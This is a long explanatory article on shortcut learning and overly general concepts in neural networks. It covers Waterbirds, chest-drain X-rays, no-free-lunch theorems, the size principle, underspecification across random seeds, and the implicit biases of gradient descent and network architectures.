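# Shortcut learning and overly general concepts: what inductive bias and regularisation can and cannot prevent

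## What does it mean for a network to learn the wrong concept?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning system solves its training task with a rule other than the one its designers intended, and the rule stops working when circumstances change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups many reported cases under this term. One image classifier relied on the grass around cows to recognise them, and failed on cows photographed elsewhere. A pneumonia detector worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. A related failure is learning an overly general concept, a category that includes everything it should but also things it shouldn't. A network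 can have either failure and still give the right answer on every training example.

### Training, and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written together as θ. It takes an input *x*, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability for each of two labels. To train it, engineers collect examples in which each input comes with its correct label *y*. They also choose a loss function ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*), which is large when the network's output for *x* is far from *y* and close to zero when the two agree. Standard training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the *n* training examples as small as possible:

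$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Minimising the average loss on the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It is "empirical" because it averages over the available examples. But the designers would like to minimise the expected loss under the training distribution, which is the process that produced those examples and could produce more.

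Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, starting from parameters θ that are either random or inherited from earlier training. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way: θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ), where *L* is the average loss and η sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training takes thousands of steps. Nothing in the formula refers to cows or pneumonia, so each step moves towards lower loss through whichever property of the input makes that possible.

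After training, engineers test the network on examples they held back. If they split one collection at random, the training and test examples come from the same distribution, and the test is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). A test on examples from another source, such as a new hospital, is out-of-distribution (o.o.d.).

A finite set of examples never determines which function a network should compute, because many rules give the right label on every training example but different labels on other inputs. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of these rules rather than another. Geirhos and colleagues use the term for all the assumptions a model incorporates, giving the choice of architecture as an example. The training procedure can also favour some rules over others (implicit regularisation), as can a deliberate constraint such as weight decay, which penalises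 large parameters (explicit regularisation).

### Too broad, too narrow, displaced

"The wrong concept" can mean several things. To distinguish them, we can treat a concept as the set of cases it applies to. Let *C* be the intended concept, for example all the images the designers would call waterbirds, and let *L* be all the images the trained network labels as waterbirds.

- If *L* contains the whole of *C* and more besides, the learned concept is too broad, or overly general.
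- If *L* lies inside *C* and leaves part of it out, the learned concept is too narrow.
- If *L* leaves out part of *C* and also takes in cases from outside *C*, the learned concept is displaced: too broad in one direction, too narrow in another.

With two labels, a network whose concept of waterbird is too broad also has a concept of landbird that is too narrow, so the description depends on which label is being discussed. The sets also contain no information about how often images occur. *L* and *C* may differ on a huge range of images that rarely appear, and the difference causes errors only when those images do appear.

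In the guitar example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, the learned concept is mostly too broad. Image classifiers recognise guitars, but they also confidently label a huge range of other images "guitar", including abstract patterns, images that resemble white noise, and some that look to people like airplanes, cats or food. These networks generalise far beyond their training images, but in a way nobody intended. With farm animals, networks make errors in both directions. They fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and they can describe a green hillside with no animals on it as a "herd of grazing sheep". These two observations come from different studies, so they don't show that a single network makes both errors, but both are errors that reliance on background would produce.

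Shortcuts tend to be displaced because they rely on spurious features. A spurious feature merely accompanies the intended concept in the training data (the grass), whereas a core feature defines it (the body of the cow). Images with cows and images with grass overlap heavily, but some show only a cow or only grass. A rule that detects grass therefore accepts empty fields and rejects cows on beaches. It would be purely too broad only if every cow stood on grass.

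A rule is a shortcut if it works on the training distribution but fails where its link with the intended concept breaks, whereas whether a concept is overly general depends on which cases it covers. A shortcut can be too broad, too narrow or displaced, and a concept can be overly general without being a shortcut. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "waterbird" is overly general, but it isn't a shortcut because it fails on its own training set. The distinction matters for repairs because narrowing a rule may leave it a shortcut. Suppose engineers add many photographs of empty pasture labelled "no cow" to the training set. Grass alone would no longer suffice, but the network could still learn "cow shape together with grass" and miss the cow on the beach.

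### Which tests a rule passes

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the tests they pass. To illustrate this, they trained a plain three-layer network to tell stars from moons in images. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between location and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes.

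Out of all conceivable rules, only some fit the training set. Of those, only some also pass an i.i.d. test, and of those, only some survive a shift in the data. For stars and moons:

| Rule for saying "star" | Training set | Test from the same distribution | Test with locations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image has a white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| The image matches a memorised training star | passes | fails | fails |
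| The object is at top right or bottom left | passes | passes | fails |
| The object has the shape of a star | passes | passes | passes |

The memorising rule is an extreme case of overfitting, which an ordinary test detects. An overfitted rule depends on accidental features of particular training images, so it is less accurate on new images than on the training set. The location rule depends on a regularity of the training distribution, so it still works on new images from that distribution. A larger test set doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the expected loss under the training distribution, and for a shortcut that loss is low.

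A single shifted test isn't conclusive, because it rules out only the shortcuts whose link to the label it breaks. Geirhos and colleagues mention that counting white pixels would also fit their training images, since the moons are smaller than the stars. To expose this rule, a test would have to vary the objects' sizes, not just their positions.

Nothing in the star and moon images marks shape as the right answer, either. People expect shape, but which rule counts as the intended one is, as the same researchers put it, "in the eye of the beholder". Designers can build part of that expectation into the architecture. The researchers note that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, would rule out the location shortcut by design. This inductive bias helps because somebody knew beforehand that location was irrelevant, but it would not prevent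 the network from relying on the pixel count.

### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for studying shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as puffins and mallards, are labelled waterbirds, and all other species are labelled landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label depends only on the bird, which is the core feature, but 95% of each kind of bird in the training set appears on the matching background, which is the spurious feature.

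Sagawa and colleagues give the total, 4,795 training images, and the size of the smallest group, 56 waterbirds on land. *Mind the GAP*, a later paper on the same benchmark, lists all four groups, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) has the same training counts:

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

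Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, where the background matches the label. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups.

A rule that uses only the background, labelling an image "waterbird" if it shows water and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Labelling every image "landbird" would give 76.8%. As a set, the rule's concept of waterbird is displaced, because it contains 1,241 training images, of which 184 show landbirds, and leaves out 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds.

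The test set removes the link between bird type and background. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), it has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, so the background rule is right exactly half the time. The average test accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues report can hide this failure, because they weight the four groups by their share of the training set, and on that measure the rule scores 95% again. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group it classifies worst, is zero. Real networks use more information from the images than this rule does, but one that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way still reached only 60.0% on its worst group.

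The Waterbirds training set contains 240 exceptions to the background rule, and an i.i.d. test set would contain them in the same proportion. The rule's mistakes don't show up in the average accuracy, but anyone who recorded the backgrounds and sorted the errors by group would find them all in the minority groups. The stars and moons data had no exceptions, so no way of sorting the i.i.d. test results would have revealed the shortcut.

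### Chest drains

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with a deliberate shortcut, whereas the shortcut in chest X-rays was unplanned. In a pneumothorax, air has leaked into the space around a lung, and the lung can collapse. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) audited an existing classifier for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's errors noticed that the pneumothorax cases it missed very often had no drain. The team then had the pneumothorax cases in the test set labelled for drains and scored the classifier separately on those with and without one.

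They measured the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure mostly reflected the cases with a drain, which made up 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set. The cases without a drain matter more clinically, because a patient with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

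A displaced concept is too narrow where it leaves out true cases, here pneumothoraces without drains, but the evidence for this is indirect. The same gap would appear if pneumothoraces without drains were simply harder to see. Later work makes that less likely to be the full explanation. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained their own classifiers and found higher confidence in pneumothorax whenever a drain was present, even in images of patients without the condition, which suggests that the concept is also too broad.

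In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) assembled training data from another public collection, CheXpert, so that three quarters of the pneumothorax images had a drain and three quarters of the remaining images had none. On test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, a conventionally trained network reached an AUC of 0.995. On images with only one of the two, it reached 0.226, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This means that in more than three quarters of the possible pairs, the network gave a patient with only a drain a higher score than a patient with only a pneumothorax. The researchers also trained small classifiers on top of two medical foundation models (large networks pretrained on medical images), which they left unchanged. The AUCs of these fell less, from 0.893 to 0.568 and from 0.898 to 0.642. The test set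 had only 100 images, and most of the drain labels came from another classifier, so the exact values deserve some caution, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

Kina and Petersen then rescaled the conventional network's scores separately for images with and without a drain, which removed the increase in score that a drain had given an image. The AUC on the disagreeing cases rose from 0.226 to 0.73, and on the agreeing cases it fell to about the same value. They conclude that the network had kept diagnostic information about the lung in its internal representation, and that the fault lay mainly in the last stage, which turns that representation into a prediction. A network can evidently encode the core feature and still base its predictions largely on the spurious one. The rescaling works only if someone records whether a drain is present for every new patient.

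## Why can correct training data leave a concept too broad?

Every star and moon in the training images of Geirhos and colleagues had the right label, but the network learned to classify them by location instead of shape. Correct labels eliminate only the rules that disagree with them. If two rules give the same output on every training input, they also have the same average loss, because the loss depends on the parameters only through those outputs. Gradient descent will still end up at one of the rules that fit, usually not at random, but the labels alone don't determine which one.

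Suppose engineers train a dog detector on 1,000 photographs of dogs, labelled "dog", and 1,000 photographs of cars, chairs and trees, labelled "not dog". Both the intended concept, "dog", and the overly general concept "four-legged animal" give the right answer on all 2,000. Another thousand photographs of dogs or cars would also fit both concepts, but a single photograph of a cat labelled "not dog" would fit only the intended one.

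### Why learning needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no bias at all can't generalise. An example from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this. Bowls of oatmeal differ in three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell), so there are eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Someone has tasted six of the eight kinds, and only four rules fit the results. For each untasted kind, two of those rules give "tasty" and two give "not tasty".

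A learner that gives equal weight to every rule that fits its training data has no basis for classifying any other input, because those rules split evenly on it. To do more than memorise, the learner has to prefer some rules for reasons that aren't in the data.

Mitchell also ordered candidate rules by generality, where one rule is more general than another if it covers all the same cases and some others. Suppose a concept is a range of whole numbers between 0 and 100, and the learner knows that 40, 50 and 60 belong to it while 5 and 95 don't. The most specific range that fits is 40–60 and the most general is 6–94. The lower end can be anywhere from 6 to 40 and the upper end from 60 to 94, so 35 × 35 = 1,225 ranges fit.

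Further examples then have very different effects depending on their label:

| New information | Ranges that still fit | Most specific | Most general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 belongs | 1,225 | 40–60 | 6–94 |
| 65 belongs | 1,050 | 40–65 | 6–94 |
| 70 does not belong | 350 | 40–60 | 6–69 |

Positive examples can show that a learned concept is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. If the learned category contains the whole intended concept, every correct positive example fits both, so none can rule out the broader one. Only a negative example that falls inside the learned category but outside the intended one can do that. Without negative examples, the rule "everything belongs" fits any training set perfectly.

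### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in several versions in the 1990s, restates the tied vote as a result about average error. If every labelling of the inputs is equally likely and error is measured only on inputs outside the training set, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly one half, the same as guessing. In the oatmeal example, whatever an algorithm predicts for the two untasted kinds, one of the four remaining rules makes both predictions right, one makes both wrong, and two make one of them right. An algorithm that predicts the opposite of the pattern so far does just as well on average.

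Mitchell argues that a learner needs a bias. However, no bias is good for every problem, because whatever it gains on some labellings it loses on others. Always choosing the most specific rule that fits is therefore no general cure for overly general concepts, since it would do well when the true concept is narrow but badly when it is broad.

The theorem is often misread as showing that all algorithms are equally good in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nothing justifies giving all labellings equal weight, and that doing so amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the labels a learner has seen then carry no information about the ones it hasn't. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a more general formula, in which an algorithm's performance depends on the inner product of two vectors, each with one entry per possible target function.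 In effect, performance depends on how well the algorithm's inductive bias matches the problems that actually arise.

There is reason to think that a learner's inductive bias can match real problems well. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, go further and argue that a single bias, towards labellings with a short description, would work in all interesting domains.

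Neither argument seems likely to help the dog detector, though. "Dog" and "four-legged animal" are both structured categories, and engineers might reasonably want either. A preference for short descriptions would favour whichever is easier to describe, which may not be the one they meant.

### The size principle

People often seem to get more out of positive examples than this. Someone who hears an unfamiliar word applied to three photographs, all of dogs, will probably guess that it means "dog" and not "four-legged animal". Bayesian models of concept learning explain why that guess can be reasonable. They compare two hypotheses about a concept, *h*₁ and *h*₂, in light of the examples *X*:

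$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid X)}{P(h_2 \mid X)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(X \mid h_1)}{P(X \mid h_2)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, meaning how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand. The second depends on how the examples came about. Under strong sampling, someone draws them at random from the concept itself. If the concept contains |*h*| equally likely cases, each particular case has probability 1/|*h*|, so *n* independent examples have probability

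$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

provided they all belong to *h*, and zero otherwise. Smaller categories get more credit for the same examples, and the advantage multiplies with each one. This is the size principle.

Suppose that dogs make up a tenth of all photographs of four-legged animals, and a learner must decide whether a word means "dog" or "four-legged animal". If the word meant any four-legged animal, three random examples would all be dogs only once in a thousand times. Each dog therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "dog" by 10, and three dogs multiply them by 1,000. A learner who began by favouring the broad meaning 10,000 to 1 would still favour it 10 to 1 after three dogs, and would need five dogs to favour the narrow one.

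Under weak sampling, the examples come from a process unrelated to the concept, and someone then labels them. Any hypothesis that agrees with the labels gives them probability 1, so the second ratio is always 1 and the odds never change. The examples might contain no cats only because nobody came across one.

In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) tested whether people reason this way. As the model predicts, participants followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified. However, they didn't follow it consistently.

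An ordinary classifier learns as if under weak sampling, even if its dog photographs were drawn at random from the intended concept. Its usual loss on one example is −log *p*(*y* | *x*), the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label *given the input*. For a photograph of a dog, the narrow rule and the broad rule can both give the label "dog" a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 whether the classifier has seen three dogs or a million. The loss doesn't account for how unlikely it would be for a thousand random four-legged animals to include no cats.

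A model of *p*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the photograph given its label, could favour a narrower category that fits the examples, because a broader one has to spread its probability over more photographs. Training on *p*(*y* | *x*) avoids the much harder task of modelling photographs, but it also loses this preference for narrower categories. A classifier may still have an inductive bias towards narrow rules, but the loss doesn't strengthen that bias as more positive examples arrive.

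### How easily the negatives go missing

Within the training data, only negative examples from the disputed region can rule out the broader concept there. If the region has probability *p* under the training distribution, then *n* independent random examples all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a region with 0.1% of the probability, 1,000 examples all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 examples.

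A real category also has many neighbours. If a dog detector could mislabel twenty kinds of animal, each making up 0.1% of images, a random training set of 1,000 images would on average miss about seven of those kinds, and a random test set of the same size would miss about as many. Even if the test set did contain one of these animals, mislabelling every animal of that kind would lower the network's expected accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

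Collecting more data at random helps with rare regions, but not with regions that the collection process excludes. When *p* is zero, (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 1 for every *n*. The empty pasture is plausibly a case like this, since people who collect photographs for a cow detector have little reason to include fields with nothing in them. Engineers can add such images deliberately, but only if they think of them. (A system that learns from reward can also run into negative examples by making mistakes of its own.)

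### What a generalisation bound covers

Learning theory does offer guarantees about inputs outside the training set, so one might hope that they settle the matter. Take a fixed collection *H* of candidate rules and *n* independent training examples from a distribution *P*. A standard bound for this case states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule *h* in *H* satisfies

$$R_P(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

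Here *R̂*(*h*) is the rule's error rate on the training examples, and *R*ₚ(*h*) is its error rate on new examples *from the same distribution P*. With a million candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.029. So, with 95% confidence, any rule that makes no training errors has an error rate below 3% on new examples from *P*.

If "dog" and "four-legged animal" both fit the training set, this guarantee is valid for both. If they disagree only on inputs that have zero probability under *P*, they have equal training error and equal true error under *P*, so no bound on *R*ₚ can separate them. Sharper bounds, including those that replace ln |*H*| with a measure better suited to neural networks, reduce the allowance for chance but still concern errors under *P*. If the detector is later used on a farm where 30% of the photographs show cats, goats and sheep, the broad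 rule will misclassify all of those photographs. The guarantee will still be true, because it never applied to the farm. A bound on error at the farm would need an extra assumption about how its photographs relate to the training data.

### Evidence from retraining the same network

Rules that fit the same training data can diverge. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether they do in practice. The paper calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

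One of their simplest examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period *D*. Early on, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.2 per day with *D* = 10 days and β = 0.6 per day with *D* = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

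For neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same pipeline repeatedly and changed little besides the random seed, which determines things like the initial parameters and the order of the examples. They checked that the resulting networks did about equally well on the standard test, and then compared them on stress tests with altered or unusual inputs. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In another they took a larger network called BiT, already trained on a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. Mean accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations across networks in brackets, were:

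| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Networks that performed almost identically on the standard test differed far more on some of the other tests. Accuracy on the standard test correlated only weakly with accuracy on the corrupted images, so it was little help in picking the robust networks. How much the networks differed depended heavily on the test, and the differences on brightness and ObjectNet were small in absolute terms.

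Some of the spread in accuracy between networks is noise, because any test set is finite. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, derived a way to subtract that noise and applied it to 1,000 ImageNet networks that differed only in their random seeds. The remaining standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary ImageNet distribution and 0.257 points, more than seven times as large, on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same categories. This supports the view that seeds matter mostly under a shift in the data, though a spread of a quarter of a point is small. Jordan leaves open why the variation appears there.

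D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether BERT, an early language model, used gender stereotypes about professions as a shortcut. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. The researchers then used sentences whose wording is enough to show who the pronoun refers to, but where a model might rely on the stereotypes instead. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and it had little relation to accuracy on the standard test. The task therefore allowed a strong reliance on the stereotype without requiring it.

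Comparing networks trained with different random seeds can reveal that the training data leave the choice of rule open, but agreement between seeds isn't evidence that the networks learned the intended concept. If all 50 copies of a network learned the same shortcut, their results would vary little because they would all fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues think their experiments underestimate how much the rules that fit the data can vary, since changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of those rules.

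They propose adding requirements, chosen for the application, that the standard test doesn't impose. In a preliminary experiment, they tried this with a model that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. The model relied partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's condition. When they removed the timestamps and retrained the model, its performance on the standard test was identical.

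## What does implicit regularisation protect against?

A learner with no inductive bias can only guess the labels of new inputs. Trained networks tend to do much better than guessing on new examples from the same distribution, often without explicit regularisation, so something about the networks or their training must favour the rules that generalise better among those that fit the training data.

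### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that networks don't generalise because they lack the flexibility to do anything else. The researchers took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained several standard networks, each with over a million parameters, using the same settings as for the real labels. The random labels had nothing to do with the images, but the networks fitted almost all of them. Without explicit regularisation, the accuracies in per cent were:

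| Network | Real labels, training | Real labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, Inception reached 85.75% test accuracy without explicit regularisation and 89.05% with weight decay and randomly cropped copies of the images. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images and 1,000 categories, a larger network trained without explicit regularisation fitted 95.2% of random labels. When trained the same way on the real labels, it classified 59.8% of the test images correctly, against 0.1% for guessing. Explicit regularisation helped,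 but most of the accuracy didn't depend on it.

The generalisation bound for a fixed collection of rules can't explain these results. If a collection can produce every assignment of two labels to *n* examples, it contains at least 2ⁿ rules, so the square root in the bound is at least √(ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59. The bound therefore guarantees at best an error rate below about 59%, which is worse than guessing. More generally, any guarantee that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must also hold for random labels, on which the CIFAR-10 networks were wrong about 90% of the time. To explain the good results on real labels, we need to know which functions training tends to reach among those that fit the data.

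### Small weights and large margins

The answer is clearest for linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. With more features than training examples, infinitely many weight vectors *w* typically fit the data perfectly. Suppose gradient descent minimises the squared error, starting from *w* = 0. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs *x*ᵢ to *w*, so *w* always has the form Σαᵢ*x*ᵢ. Zhang and colleagues point out that only one vector of this form fits the data, and that it has the smallest norm ‖*w*‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all the vectors that fit. Any other solution equals this one plus a vector *v* at right angles to every training input. Adding *v* leaves the training predictions unchanged but raises the squared norm by ‖*v*‖².

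Suppose there is a single training example with features (1, 2) and target 5. The weights (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2) all fit it, with norms of 5, 2.5 and about 2.24. Gradient descent from zero reaches (1, 2), the solution with the smallest norm. More generally, it never acquires arbitrary weights in directions absent from the training inputs, which could cause large errors on new inputs.

A small norm is far from a full explanation of why models generalise, though. Zhang and colleagues mapped the images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, into a much larger space of features and computed the minimum-norm solution that fitted every training label. Its test error was 1.2%. When they applied a set of standard filters to the images before this mapping, the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

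Classification is different, because the usual loss has no minimum to reach. With labels *y* = ±1, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−*y* *w*·*x*)). If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, larger weights in that direction always lower the loss a little further. The weights therefore grow without limit, but their direction settles down, and the direction alone determines the predicted labels. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after *t* steps

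$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

where ρ(*t*) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector *ŵ* gives the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance from the nearest training example is as large as possible. The reason is that an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. After enough steps, almost the whole gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and each further step moves the boundary away from them.

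Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/*t*, but for almost all datasets the distance from that direction falls only in proportion to 1/log *t*. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss drops by a factor of about 1,000 while the distance only halves. According to Soudry and colleagues, this helps explain why it can be worth continuing to train a network that already makes no training errors.

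The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains the benefit through margin-based generalisation bounds, which give stronger guarantees for predictors with a large margin. Those guarantees concern the training distribution, and a preference for large margins can also favour a shortcut. The theorem covers linear models and, under restrictive assumptions, the training of a single layer in a deep network. The theorem is also specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, has a different bias.

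### Low frequencies first

Networks with several layers also learn some functions earlier than others. A function has a low frequency if its output changes gradually as the input changes, and a high frequency if its output fluctuates over short distances. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that deep networks learn low frequencies faster, which they call spectral bias. For functions of a single variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) gives a learning time proportional to *k*², where *k* is the frequency, so a component with frequency 10 would take about 100 times as long to learn as one with frequency 1.

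Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, explain the mechanism using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For very wide networks, the remaining error splits into components that shrink more or less independently, roughly as

$$a_i(t) \approx a_i(0)\, e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

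where η is the step size and λᵢ depends on the kernel. Components with a large λᵢ disappear quickly. Cao and colleagues proved that when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother components are easier to learn.

This matters for noisy labels. Suppose one photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", while similar photographs are labelled correctly. To fit all of them, the network's output has to change sharply around the mislabelled photograph, which requires high frequencies. The network will therefore tend to learn the pattern shared by the other photographs first. The 2019 paper on convergence rates includes an experiment with partly corrupted labels. Accuracy on clean test data improved dramatically early in training, as expected if the network fitted the correct labels first.

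*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) also found spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with *higher* frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class. It seems a good classifier should be smooth around typical images but not necessarily elsewhere.

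### Simple functions fill more of parameter space

The preference for simple functions may exist before training starts. Many parameter settings make a network compute the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions of seven yes-or-no features. This is the same kind of problem as the bowls of oatmeal, but with 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible rules. They drew random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time.

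They measured a function's complexity *K* by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses, so *K* is low for a function that always outputs "no" and high for one whose outputs have no pattern. The probability that random parameters produce a given function *f* fell roughly as 2^(−*K*(*f*)). According to Mingard and colleagues, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had reported a similar exponential bias in 2018.

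The exponent matters because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2^*K*, so a function picked uniformly at random is almost certain to be complex. In the network, the two exponentials roughly cancel, and every level of complexity gets a similar share of the parameter space. If the bias were slightly weaker, with probability falling as 2^(−0.9*K*), the functions with *K* = 120 would together be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as those with *K* = 20.

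To test whether the bias matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues used networks with tanh as the activation function (the non-linear step between layers), because they could weaken the bias in these networks by increasing the spread of the initial random weights. They trained the networks until they fitted 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias generalised well. Networks with eight times the spread did much worse, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. When the target was very complex, both kinds did badly.

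A wider spread also changes how signals pass through the layers, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the simplicity bias caused the difference. For more direct evidence, the researchers used the measured probabilities of random functions as a prior and combined it with an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. They also found worse generalisation with a wider spread on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the full calculation was infeasible.

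### Optimiser or architecture?

The minimum-norm and maximum-margin results attribute the preference to gradient descent, but Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Neural Redshift* that much of the simplicity bias comes from the architecture. They gave networks random weights, without any gradient descent, and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by frequency, polynomial order and compressibility. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, greater depth or larger weights made the functions much more complex.

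Teney and colleagues also built a network out of sine waves so that it wasn't biased towards any frequency. Gradient descent could train this network like any other, but the network was practically useless. This suggests that gradient descent can't supply the necessary bias for every architecture.

It may not be necessary either. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) describes two relevant experiments. Chiang and colleagues trained networks without using gradients and reached test accuracies comparable to those of stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches). Geiping and colleagues trained on the full dataset at every step and still reached 95.67% on CIFAR-10. The second result is weaker evidence, because full-batch training is still gradient descent and Geiping and colleagues used explicit regularisation to make up for the missing randomness.

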